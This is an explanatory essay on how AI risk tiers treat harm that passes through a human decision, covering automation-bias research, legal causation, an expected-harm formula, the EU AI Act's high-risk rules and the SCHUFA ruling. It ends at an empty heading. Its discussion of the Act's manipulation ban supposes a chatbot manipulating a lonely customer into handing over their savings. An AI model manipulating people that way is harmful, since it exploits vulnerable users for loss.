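# Classifying AI risk when harm passes through human decisions

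## Systems that advise and systems that act

An AI system can do harm directly or through a person who uses its output. In lending, for example, one bank might use software to score and rank applicants for a loan officer, who then decides. Another might let its software refuse applicants without human review. If both banks ran the same model on the same records, it would misjudge the same people, but at the first bank an officer would still decide whether to refuse them.

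The first bank has an advisory system, which produces information, a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a person to use. The second has an acting system, whose output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. Search engines and most chatbots are advisory. The second bank's system has more causal proximity to the harm, meaning that fewer steps and fewer free human choices lie between its output and the refused loan. Lawmakers, developers and scholars disagree about whether causal proximity should affect how strictly the law treats a system.

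The disagreement matters because laws and company policies on AI often sort systems into risk tiers, which determine how heavy the developer's duties are. In the lowest tiers, a developer may have no duties beyond the general law, or may only have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. In higher tiers, the developer may have to test the system, document its data, keep logs and provide for human oversight, so that a person can understand, question, override or stop the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for permitted systems that it calls high-risk. These duties cost money and delay products, so developers have reason to argue for a low tier. If the tier is too low, the bank's applicants have little protection until after something has gone wrong.

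### Why advice might deserve a lower tier

A loan officer who sees an applicant with a steady salary at the bottom of the software's ranking can open the file, find that the software confused the applicant with someone else, and approve the loan. Nobody has that chance when the software refuses applicants by itself.

Experiments give this argument some support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Each participant judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, which the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could check the picture against a guide. When the AI's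 recommendation was wrong in those rounds, only about 18% of the public and 8% of the cadets switched to it, according to the paper's statistical model. But this measure leaves out anyone who began with the wrong answer and then received a matching recommendation from the AI. A loan officer in that position would still refuse the loan.

The applicant can also hold the officer to account. Officers can give reasons, and they can lose their jobs over repeated bad refusals. Lawmakers who want a person to answer for each refusal have grounds to favour banks that keep an officer in the process, and a lighter tier is one way to do that.

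Other arguments concern information in general. People need to ask questions and get answers, including on dangerous subjects, and many legal systems protect speech for that reason. Heavy duties on every system that answers questions would burden the people who ask them. They might also be impossible to enforce, since almost any true sentence can lead somebody to a bad decision. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* discusses Honoré's problem of where responsibility stops, and warns that without limits legal responsibility would extend "almost indefinitely". In its example, a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the child conceived as a result grows up to commit murder, but no court would blame the doctor for the victim's death.

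The points about speech and enforcement matter most for general tools such as search engines. They hardly apply to the loan-ranking program, which a bank buys for a single purpose and uses on people who have not asked it for information.

### Why people may not catch the errors

Decades of research on automation give reason to doubt how well officers work as a safeguard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. According to the review of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. An officer who refuses a sound applicant because of a low score makes an error of commission. One who approves an application with forged payslips because the software raised no alert makes an error of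 omission. Kahn and colleagues could measure only errors of commission.

Small features of the work affect how often people defer to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A bank that requires a written justification for overriding an AI recommendation, but not for accepting it, similarly adds effort to correcting the AI.

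The user's knowledge of the subject also matters. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose themselves, cites research in which non-specialists were especially prone to accept wrong AI recommendations, along with evidence that wrong recommendations can mislead trained physicians. Language models, the text-trained software behind chatbots, advise on many subjects in one consistent voice, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes, so a user who cannot check an answer can learn little about its accuracy from how it sounds.

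The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people depend more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some research in which it did and some in which it made them depend less. Still, an officer with two minutes for each file cannot phone an employer to confirm a salary, however sceptical they are.

Explanations from the software can increase over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the software's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but it takes up some of the time the bank bought the software to save.

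A further objection would hold even if officers were fairly careful. A single officer with a prejudice against self-employed applicants harms only the applicants that officer sees, who can try another bank. If forty banks license the same ranking software, a self-employed applicant may get the same low score at all forty. Officers might catch the mistake, but each would have to do so separately, while the developer could correct it once for everyone. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports the legal economist Richard Posner's proposal to place responsibility on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply. In this case that would often be the developer.

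### The legal root of causal proximity

The idea that a later human decision shields whoever came before is much older than AI. Its best-known modern defence is the book *Causation in the Law* (1959), by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which shares the book's title, sets out their view in three steps:

1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm, or a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for it.
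2. Of the countless conditions that meet this requirement, only free, informed, voluntary human actions and abnormal coincidences count as causes. The rest are background.
3. An action of this kind causes the harm only if no other such action or coincidence comes in between. If one does, the earlier action becomes background as well.

Lawyers call the later choice an intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens*. Hart and Honoré thought the law had taken this idea from everyday speech. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for them in experimental psychology, which shows that people treat human choices as special when they pick out causes.

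The British case *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) shows how far the principle can reach. A man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a fellow resident of a hostel, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the supplier's appeal against his manslaughter conviction. It held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when "a fully-informed and responsible adult" freely injects the drug and dies.

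The same principle protects the developer of the loan-ranking software only if the officer's choice to refuse the loan meets the strict conditions for an intervening act. According to the current Stanford entry, the later person must act independently of any motive the earlier person supplied, and must be free of pressure from threats or legal duty. The later person must also be seriously culpable. Carelessness is not enough, and they must usually have intended the harm or been reckless about it.

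An officer who trusts a wrong score meets few of these conditions. The score supplied the reason for the refusal, and the officer was at worst careless. The officer also did not know that the score was wrong, which was the most important fact. The man in the hostel knew that the syringe held heroin, so a closer parallel would be a mislabelled syringe. If the bank punishes officers who override the software, the choice is hardly free either. Hart and Honoré's test assumes an informed and free decider, so it does not excuse the developer when the officer is neither.

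Critics doubt that the test fits even the cases that rely on it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) questions why the judges in *Kennedy* treated a drug user craving his next dose as a model of free choice. It supports the view of the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that the more expectable a later act is, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the causal link.

Feinberg's view is close to the main rival test, foreseeability, which in its general form is whether the first person could have foreseen the harm. Some jurisdictions use a narrower version and consider only whether the first person could have foreseen the intervening act. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in his own *Causation in the Law*, describes a government department that takes young offenders on a seaside outing, where they vandalise some yachts. The offenders chose to do it, but their choice was predictable, and tort law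 (the law of civil wrongs) can hold the department responsible. Gardner also suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do. A low credit score gives the officer a reason, whereas a hardware shop that sells a crowbar gives a burglar only an opportunity.

Under this test, advice looks much closer to harm, because officers will foreseeably follow a ranking that the bank bought for them to follow. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law supports the same conclusion. As Open Casebook summarises the rule, the restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If a sloppy ranking is wrongful because officers will act on it, a refusal based on it is one of those harms.

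The foreseeability test is redundant in many cases, according to the current Stanford entry, because a court that finds someone careless for failing to foresee a harm has already decided that the harm was foreseeable. The test can also be too broad, since a developer with a million users can foresee that a few will do something foolish with an accurate answer.

Both tests developed as ways to decide who should be held responsible for harm that has already happened, whereas a regulator assigning a risk tier mainly has to predict. The older Stanford entry distinguishes between using causal ideas to assign responsibility and using them to predict what will follow from given conditions.

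### The arithmetic of expected harm

Expected harm is harm discounted by its probability, and the legal term for it, as Grady, in *Causation and Foreseeability*, points out, is simply "risk". For an advisory system it can be written as a product:

**expected harm = uses × error rate × follow rate for wrong outputs × harm per error**

The follow rate is the share of a system's outputs that people act on. This formula uses only the follow rate for wrong outputs. For a system that acts, that rate is 1 because every output takes effect.

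Suppose an advisory system gives a million answers and an acting system makes ten thousand decisions. Both are wrong 1% of the time, and each error that takes effect does one unit of harm. People act on 5% of the wrong answers. These invented figures show how the terms interact.

| | Advisory system | Acting system |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs (1%) | 10,000 | 100 |
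| Share of wrong outputs that take effect | 5% | 100% |
| Total harms | 500 | 100 |
| Harms per 1,000 uses | 0.5 | 10 |

The advisory system does one-twentieth as much harm per use but five times as much in total, because it is used 100 times as often. If the two systems have equal error rates and equal harm per error, the advisory system does more total harm when the ratio of its uses to the acting system's is greater than 1 divided by the follow rate. That threshold is 20 times as many uses at a follow rate of 5%, and between five and six times as many at 18%, the estimate for the public in the aircraft experiment. Follow rates in real work may differ a good deal from those in a survey. Researchers have measured them in the field, for example among Spanish police officers who use VioGén, a risk score for domestic violence.

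The error rate can affect how often users act on wrong answers. Kahn and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the developer halves the error rate to 0.5% but users, now more trusting, act on 10% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the total stays at 500.

The formula also has no term for people who reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification. Their own experiment suggests that people often reject good advice, but it does not yield a usable rate. The paper reports that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials, a total that includes trials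 in which the advice was wrong. The count also seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

A fuller formula would add a second product:

**uses × (1 − error rate) × rejection rate for correct outputs × harm per rejection**

If a loan officer ignores a correct score and refuses a sound applicant, whether the refusal counts as a harm from the advisory system depends on what the system is compared with. The officer might have refused the same applicant without any software, so it would be odd to blame the developer. But the refusal counts for a regulator comparing the advisory system with one that acts on its own, because the second system would have granted the loan.

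Counting the harm from correct advice that people reject can reverse which design is safer per use. If both designs handle a million decisions with a 1% error rate, the acting system causes 10,000 harms. The advisory system causes 500 harms through wrong answers that people follow. It also causes one harm each time people reject one of its 990,000 correct answers, if a rejection does as much harm as an error. On those assumptions, the advisory system stops being safer once people reject about 1% of the correct answers.

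## The EU AI Act: when ranking people for a human decision is high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts the loan software at both banks in the same tier. It lists evaluating individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, whether or not a loan officer makes the final decision. It also lists many other advisory uses, including ranking job applicants for a recruiter. The Act exempts software that plays only a minor part in a decision, and critics disagree about whether it exempts too much or too little.

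The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025), describes four levels of regulation. The law prohibits some practices, regulates high-risk systems heavily, imposes transparency duties on some other systems and does not regulate the rest.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where the high-risk level begins. The Commission, the EU's executive, published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the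 EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But regulators are likely to start from them, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) advises companies that depart from the draft to keep a record of their reasons.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The product-safety route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A system is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product.

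The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or efficiency does not count, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety does. Suppose one program suggests energy-saving settings to a building manager and another warns an engineer about a worn lift cable. Only the second seems to meet the new definition, although both depend on a person to act on the message. Classification by this route therefore depends on what would happen if the software failed, and the involvement of a person does not by itself decide it.

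The other route, in Article 6(2), runs through a list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within each area are high-risk. A system falls under one of them if its intended purpose includes that use. The intended purpose depends on what the developer (the "provider" in the Act) writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission warns that forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's marketing promotes them. A general chatbot could become high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost any task and never clearly excludes sorting job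 applications.

### Why a human decision does not lower the tier

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission states that a system's intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" for Annex III, and that a human in the process cannot change that purpose. Under a narrow qualification in paragraph 71, human involvement may help to show that the system has a minor task, such as tidying a text that someone has already finished. But a developer cannot move a system to a lower tier "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

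This reasoning is based on how the Act works, not on how often people catch errors. The EU's legislators listed high-risk systems by purpose. Legislators with more faith in loan officers could have listed only the systems that decide alone. Because the Act lists purposes, the Commission's examples of high-risk systems include both one that tests the eyesight of would-be pilots and directly determines which jobs they are eligible for, and one that ranks job candidates for recruiters, who may override it.

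One of the listed employment uses is making decisions that affect the terms of someone's work. According to the Commission's draft, this includes cases in which a manager formally makes the decision but relies significantly on the software's output.

Article 14 makes human oversight a duty. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the output, disregard it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. The article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so its drafters plainly expected some advisory systems to be high-risk and the people using them to need help.

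Awareness may not help much, because correcting the software still takes extra effort, such as writing the justification that the bank requires for each override.

### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a developer take a system out of the high-risk tier even though its purpose is on the list. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system can qualify if its developer intends it to do one of four things:

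1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
3. detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. perform a preparatory task for an assessment

"Materially influence" is the Act's version of the material influence test. Under Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system does not materially influence a decision if it does not affect the substance of that decision, and so its result. The same standard covers human and automated decisions, so it applies both to systems that advise and to systems that act.

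In paragraph 88, the Commission says that this general wording does not create a separate assessment of risk apart from the four conditions for exemption. A high-risk system must meet at least one of them to be exempt, and it may then be exempt even if some risk remains. The Commission adds that the conditions are exceptions to rules protecting fundamental rights, so developers must read them narrowly and in light of the material influence test. On this reading, evidence that recruiters mostly ignore a system's ranking would not by itself be enough to exempt it.

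**Narrow procedural tasks.** Software may sort school applications by the year group each child is applying for, or convert scanned visa documents into text and mark exact duplicates. It may not judge the material, so paragraph 93 excludes software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person assessing them, or that scores or ranks them. Such labels can affect the decision even though a person makes it, because a visa officer with a long queue may never open the pages marked "less useful".

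**Improving finished work.** Here the person must already have reached a result, which the software may refine but not replace. The draft allows software that flags contradictions in a finished report or links its conclusions to the evidence. It does not allow software that checks a decision and offers a substantially different solution, or whose changes would affect someone's rights or economic position. A program that makes a loan officer's refusal letter clearer would probably qualify, but one that recommends approving the loan would not.

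Recital 53 illustrates the exemption for detecting patterns with software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The Commission accepts that this exemption gives software a more substantive role than the others do, because a comparison with past decisions may lead someone to change a grade. It therefore requires that the teacher has finished grading and that the software does not propose a grade of its own. Whoever reviews the grade must also re-examine the material the teacher considered, so the software has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. This is the only exemption whose test includes the quality of the human review after the output.

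**Preparatory tasks** come before the assessment itself and include indexing, searching and linking files. Under paragraph 107, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in the process and its "proximity to the final human decision". Under paragraph 108, software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines may be preparatory, because it supplies general information, but software that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot be, because it plays "a decisive role".

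Under Hart and Honoré's test for legal causation, a free and informed decision between the software and the harm could relieve the developer of responsibility. In paragraph 107, however, producing output right before that decision counts against the developer, because the closer the output is to the official's judgement, the more it can influence that judgement.

The phrase "a decisive role" is too strong as a description of how people behave. In the easier rounds of the aircraft experiment, few participants switched to a wrong recommendation, however specific it was. The phrase is easier to defend as a legal presumption, because developers have to classify a system before they sell it. At that point they know whether it makes recommendations on individual cases, but nobody knows how often officials will follow them.

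### Splitting a system into harmless parts

A developer could try to use the exemptions by splitting a high-risk program into smaller ones. One module might extract qualifications from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third rank the results. On its own, the extraction module might qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks.

Paragraph 75 rules out this approach. If several AI systems together materially influence an individual decision, the Commission treats them as one system, and the exemptions for the separate modules no longer apply. The same applies to agentic AI systems, which carry out linked actions towards a goal, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and provides nothing that would materially influence the examination of individual cases.

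The rule matters more as companies build hiring tools from general-purpose agents. An agent that reads applications, searches for the applicants online and writes a memo to the recruiter may never produce a score. If the memo recommends whom to interview, the whole chain of steps would be high-risk, even though each step could look clerical.

### The bar on exempting profiling

None of the four exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about an individual, such as their work performance, economic situation, health or reliability.

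The Commission explains that grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if nobody uses the groups to predict or judge anything about the people in them. Customs software also isn't profiling when it assesses the risk of a shipment from its route and contents, because it is evaluating goods.

For software that ranks people, the profiling bar may matter more than the distinctions about procedural and preparatory tasks. A ranking of applicants by suitability is an automated evaluation of personal qualities based on personal data, so it almost certainly counts as profiling. The same is true of an individual's credit score. The Commission uses this argument for software that runs background checks on applicants and sorts them into low, medium and high risk, but it usually treats candidate rankings as high-risk because they materially influence the recruiter. A developer that disputed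 the Commission's view of material influence would still have to show that its ranking is not profiling.

The rule that systems that profile people cannot be exempt also protects the people who make the decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, software looks for recruiters who depart from company hiring policy and evaluates their personal characteristics as it does so. Software that detects departures from past decisions would normally be exempt, but this software is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A similar audit based on anonymised records of past hiring remains exempt.

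### Ranking candidates and ranking vacancies

The employment examples in the draft show how the rules combine. Each system below deals with the match between people and jobs.

| System | Who uses the output | Status in the draft | The Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for a vacancy | Recruiter | High-risk | The scores are a primary input for the shortlist |
| Ranks self-employed people on a services platform | Customer | High-risk | The ranking shapes their access to future work |
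| Picks which social media users see a job advert | Advertiser | High-risk | It affects who learns about the job |
| Ranks vacancies | Jobseeker | Not a listed use | The jobseeker starts and controls it, outside the selection process |
| Schedules interviews | Recruiter and candidates | Listed use, but exempt | The task is purely logistical |

A recruiter chooses from ranked candidates, a customer from ranked plumbers and a jobseeker from ranked vacancies. The tools that rank candidates and plumbers are high-risk but the one that ranks vacancies is not, so the presence of a human decision-maker does not explain the difference.

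The jobseeker's tool differs because its user is also the person it evaluates. A jobseeker who thinks it is steering her towards badly paid work can stop using it and search elsewhere. She cannot withdraw from a recruiter's ranking without withdrawing her application, and she may never learn that the ranking exists. The Commission also classifies as high-risk a system that caseworkers at an employment agency use to rank candidates or suggest vacancies to jobseekers. Part of that system does the same thing as the jobseeker's tool, but an institution runs it on people who depend on that institution for work.

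Interview scheduling is exempt for another reason. Recruiters use it on candidates, but its output doesn't affect who gets the job.

In job advertising, unlike the other cases in the table, the harm occurs without a recruiter rejecting anyone, because people who do not see an advert have no chance to apply. The Commission excludes adverts from the listed use if the software places them by context alone, for instance on a website for nurses, since anyone who visits the site can see them. General adverts promoting the company as an employer are also excluded, because they concern no particular vacancy.

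Some of the distinctions are narrow. Software that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt, while software that searches CV databases and public profiles by the recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. But a good search function also determines which CVs a recruiter sees first. Commercial job boards are also hard to classify, since employers pay for them and jobseekers search them. The Commission leaves out the jobseeker's tool on the basis of control, not the amount of harm. If a popular tool consistently hid senior posts from women, they could lose as many opportunities as they would through a biased advertising system.

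### Bans on systems that work through people's choices

The Act's highest tier also includes harm that passes through a human decision. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that manipulated a lonely customer into handing over their savings could meet this test even though the customer made the transfer.

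The ban is consistent with Hart and Honoré's test, which would not treat the manipulated customer's transfer as an intervening act. It does not cover most bad advice. For example, Article 5(1)(a) does not apply to a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about a mortgage without using a deceptive technique, however much money the customer loses as a result.

Regulation 2026/1744 goes further by amending the Act to prohibit, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The prohibition covers even developers who never intended this use, if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and they have not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. An image generator gives no advice, but the harm still depends on someone else's choice. The user who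 makes such an image acts freely, knowingly and culpably, which under Hart and Honoré's test would probably relieve the developer of responsibility. The legislators instead chose a test much closer to foreseeability.

### Influencing votes

Point 8(b) of Annex III makes a system high-risk if its developer intends it to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. All of that influence passes through voters' free choices. As EPD explains, the Commission's draft bases the classification on the system's aim and requires no proof that it changed a vote.

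The draft's examples include chatbots that campaign for a candidate, software that targets political adverts, and voter advice applications, which ask people for their views and suggest the closest party. A voter advice application is high-risk even if it is neutral between parties, because it recommends how a particular person should vote.

General recommender systems, which select and order the posts people see, fall outside point 8(b) even if they show political content. The Commission concedes, in a passage quoted by EPD, that they "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions", but their developers do not intend them to. Parliament proposed listing the recommender systems of large social media platforms as high-risk, but dropped the idea. General chatbots also fall outside point 8(b) if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice. EPD finds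 it unclear whether the point covers chatbots without such safeguards and asks the Commission for an explicit rule.

A developer's intention is a weak guide to expected harm. A feed that reaches most voters could change more votes by accident than a little-used advice app does on purpose. But intention is easier for regulators to check, because they can read the developer's documents. They would struggle to prove that a feed had changed an election.

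Point 8(b) is also the one place in this part of the Act where a human intermediary clearly lowers the risk tier. It excludes systems whose output does not directly reach voters, such as software that organises a campaign's staff and logistics. EPD objects to how far the draft takes this exclusion. It argues that software that analyses voter data for campaign staff should be high-risk if the results feed into targeted messages, because it is then a step towards influencing votes, even if it looks like research. This is close to the Commission's own reasoning in paragraph 75, where linked systems count as one.

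### How new uses join the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation if they fall within the annex's eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria that the Commission must consider when judging that risk. Several resemble terms in the formula for expected harm, including how widely people use the system, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect.

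When the Commission decides whether to list a kind of use, it must also consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision or recommendation before it leads to harm. Once the use is listed, a developer cannot have that decision reconsidered because a person reviews its own system's output.

Other criteria in Article 7(2) help explain the employment examples. They include whether people depend on the outcome and cannot reasonably opt out, whether they are in a weaker position than whoever uses the system, and how easily the result can be corrected or reversed. These criteria all support classifying a recruiter's ranking of candidates as high-risk, but they apply much less to a jobseeker's private search tool. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and the remedies that existing law provides. Article 7(2) assigns no weights to the criteria,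 so an advisory system could be added to the high-risk list despite effective human review if the other criteria supported adding it strongly enough.

The Commission must review the list every year and can also remove uses or change the four exemptions. Adding a use outside the eight areas would require amending the Act.

### Critics of the exemption and of the burden

Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before they release the system, they must write down their assessment, including why the system does not profile anyone, and enter the system in an EU database. The high-risk duties then do not apply to them or to the organisations that use the system. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

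Digital-rights groups see this as a loophole. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the European Digital Rights network and eight other organisations, calls Article 6(3) a "huge victory for industry lobbyists". The groups were especially alarmed by a Commission proposal to abolish registration for exempted systems. They point out that regulators can hardly request an assessment if they do not know which developers have exempted themselves.

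Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that proposal and kept registration in the 2026 amendment. But they shortened the public entry, so developers no longer have to summarise their grounds for claiming the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. The two institutions say this reduces costs for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since outsiders wanted to see the grounds so they could check whether a system posed a significant risk. Regulators can still request the full assessment, but a rejected applicant or a journalist cannot look up the developer's reasons.

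The profiling bar and paragraph 93 make it hard for developers of software that ranks people to claim an exemption in good faith. The exemption is easier to abuse for tools near the boundary, such as CV search or software that summarises a case file, because much depends on how the developer describes the task. We don't know how often developers will claim the exemption too broadly, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet.

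Critics on the other side think the requirements for high-risk systems are already excessive. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only gained time. Parliament and the Council concede that the compliance burden is heavier than expected, though they blame late standards and slow national preparations more than the rules.

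This complaint has some force because, under the Commission's reading of Annex III, neither the follow rate nor the number of users affects the classification. A small website that ranks local gardeners for householders belongs in the same tier as software that filters applicants for a multinational employer, although the householders can easily scroll down the list. The Act does soften some duties for smaller companies, such as by letting them file simplified technical documentation, and the 2026 amendment extended several of these concessions to somewhat larger firms. EDRi objects that a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of its software. That is fair, but the number of people affected does matter, and the tier doesn't account for that either.

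### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to systems classified through the product-safety route a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The official reason is that companies lacked the technical standards describing how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

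The delay may last much longer for systems already on the market. If a developer releases a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it until the developer significantly changes its design, and the developer can keep selling it to new customers in the meantime. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for rushing products out before the deadline. Many AI products are redesigned often and would come under the rules sooner, but a simple ranking program can run for years without a redesign. Until the rules apply, a candidate whom the program ranks last has to rely on older law, such as the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

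## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision, so Article 22 can protect a loan applicant even when a credit agency only supplies the score and a bank decides on the loan. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

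SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will repay their debts as the others did. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, concerned a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

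SCHUFA argued that any harm to the applicant came from the independent decision of whoever used the score, according to the National Law Review's summary. This defence resembles the argument from an intervening act. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA had already made a decision by producing the score.

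### What Article 22 restricts

Under Article 22(1), people have a right to be free of decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Although the article describes a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

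1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller (an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data).
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

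If "solely" applied to the whole path from an applicant's data to the refusal, a lender could avoid the article simply by having an employee approve each refusal the software proposed. The software would then be advisory on paper, but applicants would be no better off.

### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

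The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because in the preamble it can include "a measure" that affects someone. On this reading, calculating how likely a person is to repay a debt can be a decision.

The judges needed only one paragraph to find that the decision was solely automated, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. They did not ask whether a loan officer had reviewed OQ's application. If the score is the decision, anything an officer does with it comes afterwards and does not make the scoring less automated.

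The lender's behaviour influences how much a score affects the applicant, since a score that every lender ignores has little effect on anyone. The Wiesbaden court had asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. It had also found that banks refuse almost all consumer loan applications when the applicant's score is low. The CJEU concluded that a score with such "a determining role" itself significantly affects the applicant.

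The Court then considered what would follow if the score were only a preparatory act and the bank alone made a decision. OQ could not demand from SCHUFA the explanation that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She also could not get it from the bank, which generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. The judges saw a risk that businesses would get round Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the decision between them.

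The CJEU looked at how regularly refusals followed low scores. This is closer to Feinberg's view that a predictable later act does little to break the causal link. Hart and Honoré would instead have asked whether the bank's refusal was a free and informed choice.

The argument about the gap in protection is strong when one company produces the score and another uses it. It is weaker when a bank runs ranking software on its own records, because the bank then holds the data and makes the decision, so it can't shift responsibility to another company. The Court's broad reading of "decision" might still cover the bank's ranking, but the judges stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. They did not settle what happens when a bank officer decides with the help of the bank's own score.

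The ruling still allows credit scoring, but an agency whose clients draw strongly on its scores needs one of the three exceptions. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency must comply, not just the lender. For SCHUFA, the likely exception was a provision of Germany's federal data protection law, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the provision was valid because it regulates only the use of a score, not its production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that any national law authorising such scores must require sound statistical methods, measures against errors and discrimination, and a right to human intervention.

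### How much reliance is enough

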